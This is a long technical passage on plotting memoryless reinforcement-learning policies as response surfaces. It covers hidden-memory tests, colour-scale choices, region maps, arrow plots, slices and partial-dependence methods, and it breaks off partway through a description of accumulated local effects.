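# Reading a memoryless learned policy as a two-dimensional surface, and the limits of the reading

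## What a memoryless policy is and why it can be drawn as a surface

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, such as a controller or a game player, by trial and error. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, a set of numbers that describes the environment (a distance, a speed, the pixels of an image), and returns an action, such as a steering angle or a move in a game. The action changes the environment, and the agent receives the next observation along with a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over many steps. As Kaelbling, Littman and Moore pointed out in their 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent learns the immediate reward and what happened next, but not which action would have been best in the long run.

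The rule by which an agent turns what it observes into an action is its policy, for which the usual symbol is π. Today the policy is often a neural network, a function with a great many adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers. When training stops they stay put, and what remains is a fixed rule. If its output depends on the current observation and on nothing else, the policy is memoryless (other names are stateless and reactive):

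a = π(o)

Here o is the observation and a is the action. The same observation gives the same output at any point in a run.

Suppose o consists of two numbers. The rule then assigns an output to every point of a plane, and if the output is a single number, one can plot it as a height above that point. The resulting response surface shows the output for every input, whether the policy is a one-line formula or a network with a hundred thousand weights.

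Memory spoils this. A recurrent network carries a stored internal state from one step to the next, and its action depends on that state too. Littman (1996), in *Algorithms for Sequential Decision Making*, described the general arrangement as two parts in a row. One part computes a new memory state h from the old memory state, the latest action and the current observation, and the other part maps the memory state to an action:

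hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),  aₜ = π(hₜ)

The same observation can now lead to different actions at different times, so there is no single height to plot above it. Fixing h at some value would give a surface, but that surface would be out of date at the next step.

Whether a policy is memoryless depends on what counts as its input. In *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*, Loch and Singh (1998) gave their learner the previous one or two observations along with the current one, which amounts to a memoryless function of a longer input. In their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto likewise allow part of a state to come from memory of past sensations. A speed is often a small memory of this sort, since a sensor may compute it from two successive positions.

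### Actions, probabilities and scores

A deterministic policy returns the action itself. The height of its surface is then simply the force, the acceleration or whatever the agent controls.

A stochastic policy assigns probabilities to actions, and the agent picks an action at random according to them. The policy is still memoryless if the probabilities depend only on the current observation, even though the agent may act differently on two visits to the same point. For a choice between left and right, one surface can show the probability of going left. A continuous action takes more than one surface. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a learning unit by Gullapalli that draws its action from a normal distribution and adjusts both the mean and the variance. A surface showing only the mean would leave out how much the action varies.

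Many agents instead assign each available action a score Q(o, a), an estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes action a now, and pick the action with the highest score. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) write this rule in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* as π(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, a), where s is the state, used in place of o, and argmax means the action with the largest score. The rule divides the plane of inputs into regions with sharp borders, with one or more regions for each action that scores highest somewhere on the plane. A map of these regions does not show how far the top score is ahead of the others. Seeing that requires the scores themselves, which form a separate surface for each action.

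The policy an agent follows during training may also differ from the one it ends up with. Loch and Singh's agent at first took a random action in 20% of its steps, and they reduced that share to zero over the first 200,000 steps. They measured its performance with the randomness switched off. A surface drawn from the scores describes the policy without randomness, which chooses actions only by their scores.

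### What the lack of memory costs

In control theory, the state of an environment is all the information that bears on its future, so once the state is known, the past adds nothing. If the observation contains the whole state, and there are finitely many states and actions, then some deterministic memoryless policy performs at least as well as any other policy.

When the observation leaves out part of the state, two situations that call for different actions can look the same. Whitehead and Ballard named this problem perceptual aliasing in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan worked out how bad it can get, using an example with only two states and two actions, A and B. Both states produce the same observation, but A is right in one and B is right in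 the other. The right action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong action gives −R and leaves the agent where it is.

A deterministic memoryless policy must always take the same action. At best it earns R once, moves to the other state, and loses R at every step after that. Choosing between A and B by coin flip averages zero reward. Alternating between them loses R at most once and then earns R at every step, but the agent must remember its last action. The table gives the total discounted rewards, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, with γ between 0 and 1.

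| Policy | Total discounted reward | With R = 1 and γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Right action every time (sees the state) | R/(1 − γ) | 10 |
| Alternating, from the worse start (needs memory) | −R + γR/(1 − γ) | 8 |
| Coin flip (memoryless) | 0 | 0 |
| One fixed action, from the better start (memoryless) | R − γR/(1 − γ) | −8 |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is 2γR/(1 − γ). Singh and colleagues call the loss arbitrarily high because R can be as large as one likes. That partly reflects the choice of units, since multiplying every reward by a thousand multiplies every gap by a thousand too. The order of the rows is more informative, because it shows that the best fixed action does worse than choosing by coin flip whenever γ is above one half.

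Aliasing also means that one point on a response surface can stand for several hidden states, so the action there is a compromise among them. Singh and colleagues define the value of an observation as an average over the hidden states behind it, weighted by how often each occurs when that observation appears. Those weights depend on the policy itself. They also give an example in which the agent has only one real choice, and any shift towards one action raises the value of one observation and lowers that of another, so no policy is best for every observation. Judging a surface point by point, as if each action had to be the best one for its own observation, can therefore be misleading.

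Finding the best compromise is also hard. Littman showed in 1994 that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. The 1996 thesis gives the example of a walk home from a store. The walker will probably end up in one of two places that both look like woods, and home is to the left in one and to the right in the other. Always turning the same way can leave the walker in the woods forever, so the average journey is infinitely long. The best random policy goes right with probability 2 − √2, an irrational number close to 0.59, and left otherwise.

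These are worst cases, though, and Loch and Singh tested memoryless policies on more ordinary problems. In a maze where the agent sees only its eight neighbouring squares, the best memoryless policy needed 416 steps in total to reach the goal from all 46 starting squares, against 404 for an agent that always knows where it is. In a simulated office with unreliable sensors, their memoryless policy reached the goal in 77% of trials, compared with 44.6% for the best earlier policy with memory and 58.6% for a hybrid method, though the hybrid took fewer steps in the median (51 against 73). Memory helped much more in a third problem, a small grid with a penalty square. Three squares looked alike to the agent, and the action that was safe beside the penalty was a poor one elsewhere. The best memoryless policy averaged a reward of 0.024 per step, and adding a single past observation raised that to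 0.1124.

Loch and Singh suggest that most well-designed engineering problems may have good policies with little or no memory. Their four test problems are too few to establish this, but it is reasonable to check whether such a policy works before using a recurrent network. A learned controller for a car that smooths traffic also turned out not to need memory.

### A toy controller

A hand-made example is useful here because there is nothing hidden in it. Take a mass of one unit on a frictionless track. Let x be its distance from a target, negative to the left and positive to the right, and v its speed, positive when it moves to the right. The controller pushes with a force

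π(x, v) = −0.5x − v, limited to between −1 and 1,

where a positive force pushes to the right. Nine points of its surface look like this:

| | v = −1 | v = 0 | v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = −2 | 1 (2 before the limit) | 1 | 0 |
| x = 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| x = 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 (−2 before the limit) |

The force is zero along the line v = −0.5x. On this line the mass is approaching the target at a speed that suits its distance, so the controller applies no force. At higher values of v the force is negative, and at lower values it is positive. Close to the line, the surface is a tilted plane on which the force falls by 0.5 for each unit increase in x and by 1 for each unit increase in v. The plane ends at the lines v = −0.5x − 1 and v = −0.5x + 1, where the formula reaches 1 and −1 respectively. Beyond them the surface is flat because the force is at its limit, and small changes in x or v don't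 affect it.

The table alone would mislead, because its nine entries are all −1, 0 or 1 and the controller can also produce forces between these values. At x = 1 and v = 0, for example, the force is −0.5. A reader who had only the table might take the controller for a switch with three settings.

The toy example also shows what happens when part of the state is hidden. If we remove v from the inputs and keep a = −0.5x, with the same limits, the mass behaves like a weight on a frictionless spring. It speeds up toward the target, overshoots, comes back, and never settles. If the policy remembered just one earlier position, it could estimate the speed and restore the braking.

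Engineers drew surfaces like this long before neural networks were trained as controllers. Fuzzy controllers, which blend rules such as "if the error is large and growing, push hard", commonly come with a plot of the output over two inputs. Engine maps similarly plot values such as ignition timing against engine speed and load.

### Four meanings of "why did it do that?"

The toy controller's formula is already a kind of explanation. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2024) uses "interpretability" only for a property of the model itself and "explainability" for something done to a model afterwards. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviews more than 250 papers, makes much the same distinction between intrinsic and post-hoc explanations. Its intrinsic explanations include rules, equations and small decision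 trees. The toy controller is interpretable in this sense, but a trained network with the same two inputs generally is not. Drawing the network's surface is a post-hoc explanation, though an unusually faithful one, since it loses only what falls between the plotted points.

How much such a drawing explains depends on how explainability is defined. Qing and colleagues cite one definition as the degree to which people can consistently predict a model's output, and another as the degree to which they can understand its decisions. A two-input surface meets the first definition about as well as anything could. Whether it meets the second is harder to settle, because "why did it do that?" can mean at least four things. Suppose the mass is at rest at x = 2 and the controller pushes with a force of −1.

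The question may be about mechanism, meaning the steps between the input and the output. In the toy example, those steps are a multiplication, a subtraction and a limit. A stored table or a neural network could return the same force through quite different steps.

The question may be about how training led the policy to respond this way. The toy policy wasn't trained, since a person set the numbers 0.5 and 1 by hand. For a learned policy, the answer would involve the reward, the learning algorithm, and the observations the policy happened to encounter during training.

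Or it may be about the goal. "To bring the mass to rest at the target" is correct here because the designer intended that. With a learned policy, people may use "goal" to mean the reward it was trained on or an aim they attribute to the agent itself, and these can differ.

Finally, the environment helps determine what the policy observes. The mass may have reached x = 2 because of a gust of wind or an earlier push from the controller. Each action helps produce the next observation, an arrangement engineers call a closed loop.

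*Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) proposes a related division into mechanism, development, function and evolution, adapted from Nikolaas Tinbergen's four questions about animals. Mechanism and development correspond roughly to the first two meanings above. Function covers the consequences that make a behaviour persist, for instance because it appeals to users or companies, so it is not quite the same as a goal. Evolution covers the incentives and inherited designs that helped the behaviour spread. The environment is counted as part of the mechanism. In the paper's example, a driverless car's lane changes depend on its driving policy but also on how well it detects objects and how promptly its steering responds. For reading a response surface, it is better to separate the mechanism from the environment, because the surface shows how the policy responds to a given x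 and v but not how the car, or the mass on its track, will move next.

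## Choosing what to plot and drawing it

A policy has a single surface only if it really is memoryless, so it makes sense to test for hidden memory before drawing anything.

### Testing for hidden memory

To check whether a policy is memoryless, one can feed it the same input, the probe, after two or more different histories. With a car controller, one history could be a minute of heavy braking and another a minute at a standstill. The check compares the policy's outputs before any random choice of action. A memoryless policy returns the same numbers each time, apart from rounding differences in the last few digits. The check needs several dozen probes, because a policy may use its memory only in some situations. Agreement doesn't prove that there is no memory, since the histories tried may not include one that would reveal it. It also helps to check the program for anything it stores between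 steps.

The test should cover the whole path from the sensors to the action. Suppose the toy controller gets its speed from a noisy sensor, and a filter smooths the readings:

v̂ₜ = 0.8 v̂ₜ₋₁ + 0.2 vₜ

vₜ is the latest reading and v̂ₜ is the smoothed speed that reaches the controller. The probe is x = 1 and v = 0. If the mass has been at rest for a long time, v̂ is 0 and the force is −0.5. If it was moving at a speed of 1 until the previous step, v̂ is 0.8, the formula gives −1.3, and the limit cuts this to −1. The same sensor readings therefore lead to two different forces. Feeding x and v̂ directly into the controller would correctly show no memory, because the controller is a memoryless function of those two inputs. One can therefore draw its surface over x and v̂, as long as the v̂ axis is labelled "smoothed speed".

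A network's input can include history even when the network has no memory. Game-playing agents often receive the last few screen images stacked into one input so that they can detect motion. Any plot then depends on what the older images contain. Filling the stack with copies of one image is easy, but it represents a scene in which nothing moves.

Running normalisation is easier to miss. Many training programs subtract a running average from each input and divide the result by a running standard deviation. If the program keeps updating these two numbers after training, the network's response to a given speed drifts. A speed of 12 m/s becomes 1 when the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, but 0.25 when they are 11 and 4. Saving both numbers with the network and freezing them prevents this drift.

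The previous action may also be an input, as the previous advisory is in aircraft collision-avoidance systems. Each previous action then has its own surface. Some controllers limit how much the action can change from one step to the next. This limit acts after the network and doesn't change its output, but it makes the final action depend on the previous one.

### Before or after the limits

A network's raw output often differs from the action that reaches the environment. A program may clip the output to the range the machine can handle, and a failsafe may then override it. For the toy controller, the raw output is the tilted plane without the flat areas.

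The raw output is better for studying what the network computes, and the final action is better for predicting what the car or the mass will do. A plot of the final action can make a network look cautious when a failsafe does all the braking. In a plot of the raw output, readers may find meaning in differences between values beyond the limit. At x = 2 and v = 1, for example, the toy formula gives −2, but −5 would have had the same effect on the mass. Training does little to determine which of two such values a network produces, so hills and valleys beyond the limit may be accidents.

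A good compromise is to plot the clipped output and outline the areas where the limit or the failsafe is active. If the failsafe also depends on something other than the two plotted inputs, such as the distance to a second car, the outline is valid only for the stated value of that distance.

### Which output to plot

For a continuous action, the obvious choice is the mean, which is also the most probable action when the actions follow a normal distribution. When the distribution has two peaks, the mean can be misleading. For example, if a policy steers around a post by going left half the time and right half the time, its mean action is straight ahead into the post, an action the policy never takes.

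Plotting the most probable action avoids this problem, but it hides how close the decision was. An action with a probability of 0.51 looks the same as one with 0.99. Plotting the probability of one action shows that difference, but not how the remaining probability is divided among the other actions. If "left" has a probability of 0.4, it is the most probable action when three other actions have 0.2 each, but not when "right" has 0.6. Because the probabilities add up to 1, showing all of them takes one fewer plot than there are actions.

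For a policy that scores actions, one can also plot the gap between the best score and the second-best. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) defines scores on the assumption that the agent returns to its policy after the action being scored. A gap of 0.1 then means that taking the second-best action once would lower the agent's expected total reward by 0.1. The plot doesn't show which action is best, so it belongs next to a map of the actions. Gaps also can't be compared between policies trained on different rewards, because their size depends on the reward's units.

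Small gaps are easy to misread. A controller that acts a hundred times a second can correct a poor action a hundredth of a second later, so its gaps tend to be small everywhere, even where repeatedly making the wrong choice would cause a crash. A trained network's scores are also only estimates, so a gap smaller than their usual error is weak evidence that one action is better than another.

### Axes, range and grid

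Networks often receive normalised inputs, but a reader needs the original units, such as metres and seconds. Multiplying a normalised value by the standard deviation and adding the average recovers the original value. Mishra and colleagues' plotting tool relies on inputs that an expert in the subject can understand. In one of their examples, a program that recommends HIV drugs, the inputs include the number of infected lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. They left out games played from pixels because finding understandable inputs in an image is still an open problem.

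A policy that takes images as input can still be plotted if the image shows an object that can be moved. You can place the object at each position, produce the image, and run the network on it. The object's two coordinates then serve as the axes, although the network never receives them as numbers.

The range of each axis should come from the inputs recorded over many runs of the policy from realistic starting points, and should cover nearly all of them. If the toy controller's mass always starts at rest between x = −2 and x = 2, solving its equation of motion shows that its speed never exceeds about 0.65 and that the force never needs to be cut off at the limit. In a square plot with both axes running from −2 to 2, the flat areas at the limit take up exactly half of the picture. The mass never enters them, so they show nothing about how the controller behaves in these runs.

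Even a well-chosen rectangle usually has unvisited corners, because the inputs are related. At x = 2, for example, the mass is never moving further out. Plotting the recorded inputs as faint dots over the surface makes these corners easy to spot. A trained network's outputs there are extrapolations, which may matter if the environment changes or the system starts from an unusual point. The dots also depend on which runs were recorded, so different starting points can give a different range.

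The program evaluates the policy at a grid of points. Suppose that a trained version of the toy controller pushes the wrong way in a patch 0.05 wide in each direction. With 20 points on each axis, the points are 4/19, or about 0.21, apart. For a patch somewhere in the interior of the plot, the chance that a column of points runs through it is 0.05/0.21, or about 0.24, and the chance for a row is the same. A grid point lands in the patch only if both happen, and the chance of that is 0.24 × 0.24, or about 6%.

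| Points per axis | Spacing | Evaluations | Chance of hitting the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.21 | 400 | 6% |
| 41 | 0.10 | 1,681 | 25% |
| 81 | 0.05 | 6,561 | 100% |

A small network can do several thousand evaluations in well under a second, so there is rarely a good reason to use only 20 points. Some programs reduce computation by adding points only where neighbouring outputs differ. This sharpens borders but doesn't help find an isolated patch, because no difference shows up until a point lands inside it. Many plotting programs also blend the colours between grid points, so the picture looks equally smooth with 20 points or 200, and the reader can't tell how much of it is interpolated. Drawing each grid point as a plain square avoids this.

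### Heat maps, contours and the choice of colours

A heat map uses colour to show the output at each pair of inputs. Contour lines connect points with equal output, like the height lines on a hiking map, and they lie close together where the output changes quickly. The toy controller's contours are parallel straight lines. The contour at zero is the most useful because the force changes direction there. A contour at exactly −1 doesn't work well because the force equals −1 across a whole area, which leaves the program no line to draw. A contour at −0.95 marks the edge of that area instead.

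Colour communicates exact numbers poorly. *A Testing Environment for Continuous Colormaps* (2020) cites Pizer for the view that contours, or a display of the value under the mouse pointer, work better. A few labelled contours are easy to add to a heat map. Contours alone miss a bump that stays between two levels, but the colours underneath can show it.

People have long argued about colour scales, mostly about the rainbow scale, which runs from blue through green and yellow to red. The usual guidelines, as *Science in a Blink* (2024) sums them up, are that equal steps in the data should look like equal steps in colour, and that the scale should have no abrupt changes that a viewer could mistake for a feature. The rainbow scale breaks both guidelines. Its lightness rises and falls, with bright yellow partway along, and *Good Colour Maps* (2015) warns that these reversals upset the order in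 which viewers rank the colours. On a policy surface, the yellow band could easily pass for a ridge or a border between two kinds of behaviour. The rainbow scale also confuses people with impaired colour vision.

The experimental results are more mixed than the guidelines. In *Graphical Perception of Continuous Quantitative Maps* (2018), Reda, Nalawade and Ansah-Koi tested nine colour scales on computer-generated terrain maps that ranged from smooth to very detailed. They recruited people online and screened them for normal colour vision. In the first experiment, 90 people had to click on a point with a given height. In the second, 126 people judged which of two marked squares contained the steeper terrain. In the third, 165 people chose which of six height profiles matched the line between two markers. The table gives the results for four of the scales. "Better" means that the scale had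 a statistically reliable advantage over a grey scale, and that this advantage grew as the maps became more detailed.

| Colour scale | Error in finding a height (grey = 1) | Comparing steepness | Matching a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 0.20 | better | no reliable gain |
| Spectral (red to blue through yellow) | 0.30 | no reliable gain | better |
| Cool–warm (blue to red through white) | 0.44 | better | better |
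| Single-hue blue | 0.84 | no reliable gain | no reliable gain |

The errors in the table are converted from the logarithms in the paper. Reda and colleagues write that the rainbow scale cut the error by about 2.3 "orders of magnitude", but their logarithm has base two, so this is a factor of about five, not two hundred. That is still a large gain for a scale that experts advise against. On the smoothest maps, no colour scale did reliably better than grey in the second and third experiments. Many policy surfaces are smooth, so the choice of colour scale may matter less for those two tasks than people debating it suggest.

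Reda's later *Rainbow Colormaps* explains part of the disagreement. In that study, 70 people each completed 36 trials in which they saw six small maps and had to choose the one that didn't belong. Two maps actually differed from the rest, one in its overall distribution of high and low areas and the other in some faint bean-shaped patterns. Reda had adjusted the two differences beforehand so that people found them about equally often. With the rainbow scale, people overwhelmingly picked the map with the different overall distribution. With a single-hue blue scale, they picked the two about equally often but spotted fewer differences in total. Strong colours seem to divide a map into a few zones, which brings out its broad layout but hides small variations within a zone.

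The best scale for seeing the general shape of a policy surface is therefore a poor one for finding a small faulty patch. The simplest response is to draw the heat map twice, once with a colourful scale and once with a single hue. A further experiment by Reda supports this, since people did substantially better when they could switch between two scales. *Rainbow Colormaps Are Not All Bad* (Ware, Stone and Szafir, 2023) also defends the rainbow for selected applications. A published figure may still be hard to read for people with impaired colour vision, whom Reda's experiments excluded.

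Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, found that the ranking of colour scales also changes with the distribution of the plotted values. At each point of the picture, their measure multiplies how fast the colour changes per unit of output by how fast the output changes from that point to its neighbours. If most of the outputs fall within a narrow range, only the colours in that range count. Raw network outputs often have this problem. If most of them lie between −1 and 1 but one unvisited corner reaches −30, a scale stretched over the full range leaves almost no colour differences within that narrow range. Setting the colour limits from the visited states fixes this, provided that the plot marks where the output falls outside them.

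### Actions with a sign

Many actions have a natural zero, such as the point between braking and accelerating or between pushing left and pushing right. Readers usually want to know the sign first, and a diverging colour scale shows it directly. It has a neutral colour at zero, often white, and a different hue on each side, with stronger colour for larger actions.

A diverging colour scale only works if its neutral colour sits at zero. Plotting programs usually stretch the scale from the lowest value to the highest. If a car's acceleration runs from −3 to 1 m/s², the middle of the scale is at −1, so moderate braking appears white and coasting at zero has the colour of acceleration. Setting the limits to −3 and 3 puts zero back in the middle, but acceleration then gets only the palest third of its colours. One could stretch the positive side separately, but then equally strong reds and blues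 no longer represent equally strong actions, and the plot needs a note saying so.

Small positive and negative values are hard to tell apart because both are drawn close to the neutral colour. A black contour at zero separates them. For some actions, the natural centre isn't zero. If the policy sets a target speed, zero just means a stopped car, so it is more useful to centre the scale on the current speed of traffic. The plot then shows where the policy sets a speed faster or slower than traffic.

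### Flat maps and perspective surfaces

The third way to draw a continuous output is as a landscape in perspective, with the output as height. These pictures are popular, and people judge heights more accurately than colours, but the hills hide whatever lies behind them.

Kraus, Angerbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing 2D and 3D Heatmaps for Comparative Analysis*, measured both effects with 48 people in four groups, two using an ordinary screen and two using virtual reality. In one task, people saw two maps with a pair of markers on each and judged which pair differed more in value. On the screen, the median score was 0.90 with 3-D maps and 0.65 with flat ones. In another task, people decided whether one map was a rotated or mirrored version of the other. They scored 1.00 with flat maps and 0.75 with 3-D ones, and took a median of 9 and 30 seconds respectively. The comparison doesn't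 fully isolate the effect of 3-D, because the two 3-D maps lay on top of each other and people could move them, while the flat maps were side by side. A 3-D picture on a printed page can't be moved, so it probably has less of an advantage.

Wiederich, in *Heat to Height*, found a similar advantage for reading values. In 4,072 trials, 196 students estimated the ratio between two marked values using flat maps, 3-D maps on a screen and 3-D-printed models. They were less accurate with the flat maps and did equally well with the screen and printed models. Wiederich also points out that there is no correct way to translate colour into height. Anyone drawing a perspective surface must choose a vertical scale, and the same policy can look gradual or abrupt depending on the scale.

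In a medical study, by contrast, flat diagrams worked better than 3-D models. According to the Harvard Gazette's *A better view of heart disease* (2011), the accuracy of diagnosis rose from 39% with a rainbow-coloured 3-D model of the arteries to 91% with a flat diagram in different colours, so that increase combines two changes. Across both colour scales, the 21 medical students who took part found an average of 56% of the diseased regions in 3-D and 77% on the flat diagrams. The result is only loosely relevant to policy surfaces, because the 3-D model showed the actual shape of the arteries and didn't use height to show a value. But it fits with Kraus and colleagues' second task. Searching a whole picture is harder when part of it is hidden, while height makes it easier to compare a few marked points.

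Reading a policy mostly means finding borders, flat areas and odd patches, so a flat heat map with contours is the better default. A perspective view, ideally one the reader can rotate, can help as a second picture, especially for a cliff or a fold. Drawing several surfaces in one perspective view, such as the scores of four actions, is rarely a good idea because the surfaces hide each other. *A Study on 3D Surface Graph Representations* (Nguyen and Karim, 2018) reports this problem with maps of groundwater. Separate plots with identical axes and colours are easier to compare.

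### Region maps

When the policy chooses from a short list of actions, a region map gives each action its own colour. The colours should have no obvious order unless the actions do. Shades from light to dark suit actions such as "weak, medium, strong" but would suggest a false ranking for "left, up, right".

Smoothing is especially harmful when the plot shows discrete actions. Suppose the program stores "brake" as 0, "coast" as 1 and "accelerate" as 2. Where a braking region touches an accelerating one, blending neighbouring values produces 1s between the 0s and 2s, so the plot shows a thin strip of coasting that doesn't exist. A real strip of coasting can also vanish there if it is narrower than the grid spacing. If a border looks suspicious, it is worth plotting that area again on a finer grid.

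The regions also make the policy look more certain than it is near a border, because the colour there is as solid as it is far away. Fading the colour where the gap between the two best scores is small, or where the chosen action has a low probability, shows which decisions are close.

### Arrows

If the actions are movements, arrows can show them more directly than colours. Researchers used this method on a maze-solving network whose agent, a mouse, can go right, left, up or down, or stay where it is. They placed the mouse on every open square of a maze, ran the network each time, and turned the resulting probabilities into one arrow per square:

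arrow = (p(right) − p(left), p(up) − p(down))

Suppose the probabilities are 0.7 for right, 0.1 for left, 0.03 for up, 0.07 for down and 0.1 for staying. The arrow's horizontal part is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 and its vertical part is 0.03 − 0.07 = −0.04. The arrow (0.6, −0.04) points to the right and very slightly down. It is also the mouse's average movement in one step, measured in squares, if no wall is in the way.

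Adding up the movements loses information. Five probabilities that sum to 1 contain four independent numbers, and the arrow keeps two. Each of the following policies has the arrow (0.6, −0.04):

| Right | Left | Up | Down | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 0.78 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The mouse in the second row never goes left and stands still on more than a third of its steps, while in the third row it never stands still and goes left on almost one step in five. Moving equal amounts of probability from "stay" to "left" and "right" never changes the arrow, and the same is true of "up" and "down".

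The arrow is most ambiguous when it has no length. The mouse may be certain to stay, or it may always move, going left or right with equal probability. In a maze, the second case could be a fork where both ways look equally good, which a reader would want to examine. Drawing a separate arrow for each movement, with its length or darkness showing the probability, distinguishes the two cases. This crowds the picture, so it is often easier to start with single arrows and draw the separate ones only for squares where the single arrow is short.

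If a policy's action is continuous and has two components, such as a push in any direction across a floor, an arrow can show the action directly, without any adding up. If the action is random, the arrow shows its mean, which can hide a choice between two opposite pushes because they cancel out.

### What to state next to the plot

Anyone who wants to check or redraw a plot needs the following:

- the saved version of the policy, and the outcome of the hidden-memory test
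- the plotted output with its unit, and whether it comes before or after clipping and failsafes
- for a random policy, whether the plot shows a mean, a probability or the most probable action
- the two inputs with their units, and the runs that determined their range
- the value of every other input, or the method of averaging over it
- the number of grid points on each axis, and any smoothing between them
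- the limits of the colour scale and the value at its neutral colour, or the rule for the length of the arrows

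## Policies with more than two inputs

A surface plot can show only two inputs, and most policies have more. The simplest solution is to fix all but two inputs at chosen values and plot the output over those two. This plot, called a slice, is exact as long as the fixed inputs keep those values. For example, a slice of the traffic-smoothing controller can show its output for one speed of the car ahead.

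### Slices and grids of slices

Suppose the toy controller also measures the wind w, which pushes the mass to the right when w is positive, and corrects for it. Before the limits,

π(x, v, w) = −0.5x − v − w

The slice at w = 0 is the same tilted plane as before. At w = 0.5 the plane has the same slopes but is 0.5 lower everywhere, so the line of zero force moves from v = −0.5x to v = −0.5x − 0.5.

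Now suppose the third input is a load m instead, and the controller multiplies its force by it:

π(x, v, m) = m(−0.5x − v)

Here the line of zero force doesn't move, but the plane is three times as steep at m = 3 as at m = 1. The slices at w = 0 and m = 1 are identical, so a reader who has only one slice can't tell whether the third input shifts the surface, stretches it or has no effect.

People often fix the other inputs at their averages, which can produce a situation that never occurs. For example, an input that is 1 when the next lane is free and 0 when it isn't may average 0.4, a value it never takes. It is safer to copy the fixed values from an observation recorded during a run, then redraw the slice with observations from other situations.

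If it isn't clear which two inputs matter, one can draw a picture for every pair. *Visualization of High-dimensional Scalar Functions Using Principal Parameterizations* (2018) describes the usual layout, a square grid with one row and one column per input. The picture for inputs 2 and 5 goes where row 2 meets column 5, and the diagonal can hold a curve for each input alone. The half below the diagonal repeats the half above it with the axes swapped, so n inputs need n(n − 1)/2 different pictures. These pictures cover only one setting of the fixed inputs. The last column of the table gives the number of slices if each fixed input takes three values.

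| Inputs | Pairs | Slices with three values per fixed input |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 10 | 270 |
| 10 | 45 | 295,245 |
| 3,136 | 4,915,680 | about 10¹⁵⁰² |

Looking through the pairs in the bottom row alone would take 57 days at one picture per second. *FuNNscope* (2022), a tool for viewing how a network's training error depends on its weights, draws one-input slices instead, so there are only n curves to view. But each curve still depends on the values of all the other inputs.

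### Averages and individual curves

Instead of picking one setting for the other inputs, one can average over many. Let x_S stand for the one or two inputs on the axes and x_C for all the others, and record N observations while the policy runs. The partial dependence is

F(x_S) = (1/N) Σᵢ π(x_S, x_Cⁱ)

where x_Cⁱ are the other inputs in observation i. To compute it, take a point on the grid and write its values into all N recorded observations, leaving everything else in them unchanged. Run the policy on each altered observation and average the N outputs. Then do the same at the next grid point.

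In *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013), Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues proposed keeping the N outputs separate. With one input on the axis, each recorded observation has its own curve, πⁱ(x₁) = π(x₁, x_Cⁱ), which they call an individual conditional expectation curve. The partial dependence is the average of these curves.

The two can give opposite impressions. An example is the policy π = x₁·x₃, where x₃ is +1 or −1 equally often and independent of x₁. A controller that steers a car along a line needs something like this, because the steering correction changes sign when the car reverses.

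| x₁ | Curve with x₃ = 1 | Curve with x₃ = −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The average is flat even though x₁ changes the action by 2 over this range whichever way the car is going. The policy takes the average action, 0, only at x₁ = 0.

Fitted models behave the same way. Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 data points in which the outcome rose by 5 for each unit of one input when another input was positive, and fell by 5 when that other input was negative. They fitted a model made of many small decision trees. Its partial dependence was nearly flat, while the individual curves formed a cross. The average was also flat in a model of 156 patients in a depression trial, who had received either cognitive therapy or a drug. For individual patients, the predicted difference between treatments ranged from −3 to +3 points on a standard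 depression scale. The model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones.

If the curves are parallel, the input on the axis adds the same amount to the output whatever the values of the other inputs. Parallel curves are easier to recognise after subtracting each curve's value at a common point, so that all of them are zero there. Thousands of curves in one plot hide each other, as *VINE* (2019) points out, so it helps to draw only a sample and colour each curve by the value of a third input.

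With two inputs on the axes, each observation has its own surface, and overlaid surfaces are hard to read. One can instead show the average and standard deviation across the N surfaces as two side-by-side heat maps, again after subtracting each surface's value at a common point. The average describes every recorded situation where the standard deviation is close to zero, but it may describe none of them where the standard deviation is large.

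### Inputs that move together

Averaging has another problem when inputs depend on each other. Suppose a car has two speed sensors on the same axle, with readings x₁ and x₂ scaled to run from 0 to 1. The readings are always almost equal, and all speeds are equally common. The policy sets the braking force to

π(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + 10(x₁ − x₂)²

In normal driving the last term is practically zero. It reflects how the network happens to behave when the sensors disagree, which never occurred in training. But the partial dependence at x₁ = 0 combines that reading with every recorded value of x₂, including values near 1. Most of the combinations it averages over are inputs the policy never receives.

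An alternative is to average only over the observations in which x₁ is close to the given value. This avoids the impossible combinations, but x₂ is high when x₁ is high, so the curve shows the effect of both inputs.

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced accumulated local effects to avoid both problems. The idea is to average small changes in the output instead of the output itself:

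A(x₁) = ∫ E[∂π/∂x₁ | x₁ = z] dz − constant

The integral runs from the lowest recorded value up to x₁, and E[… | x₁ = z] is the average over observations in which x₁ equals z. In practice the computation goes like this:

1. Divide the recorded range of x₁ into intervals that contain about equally many observations.
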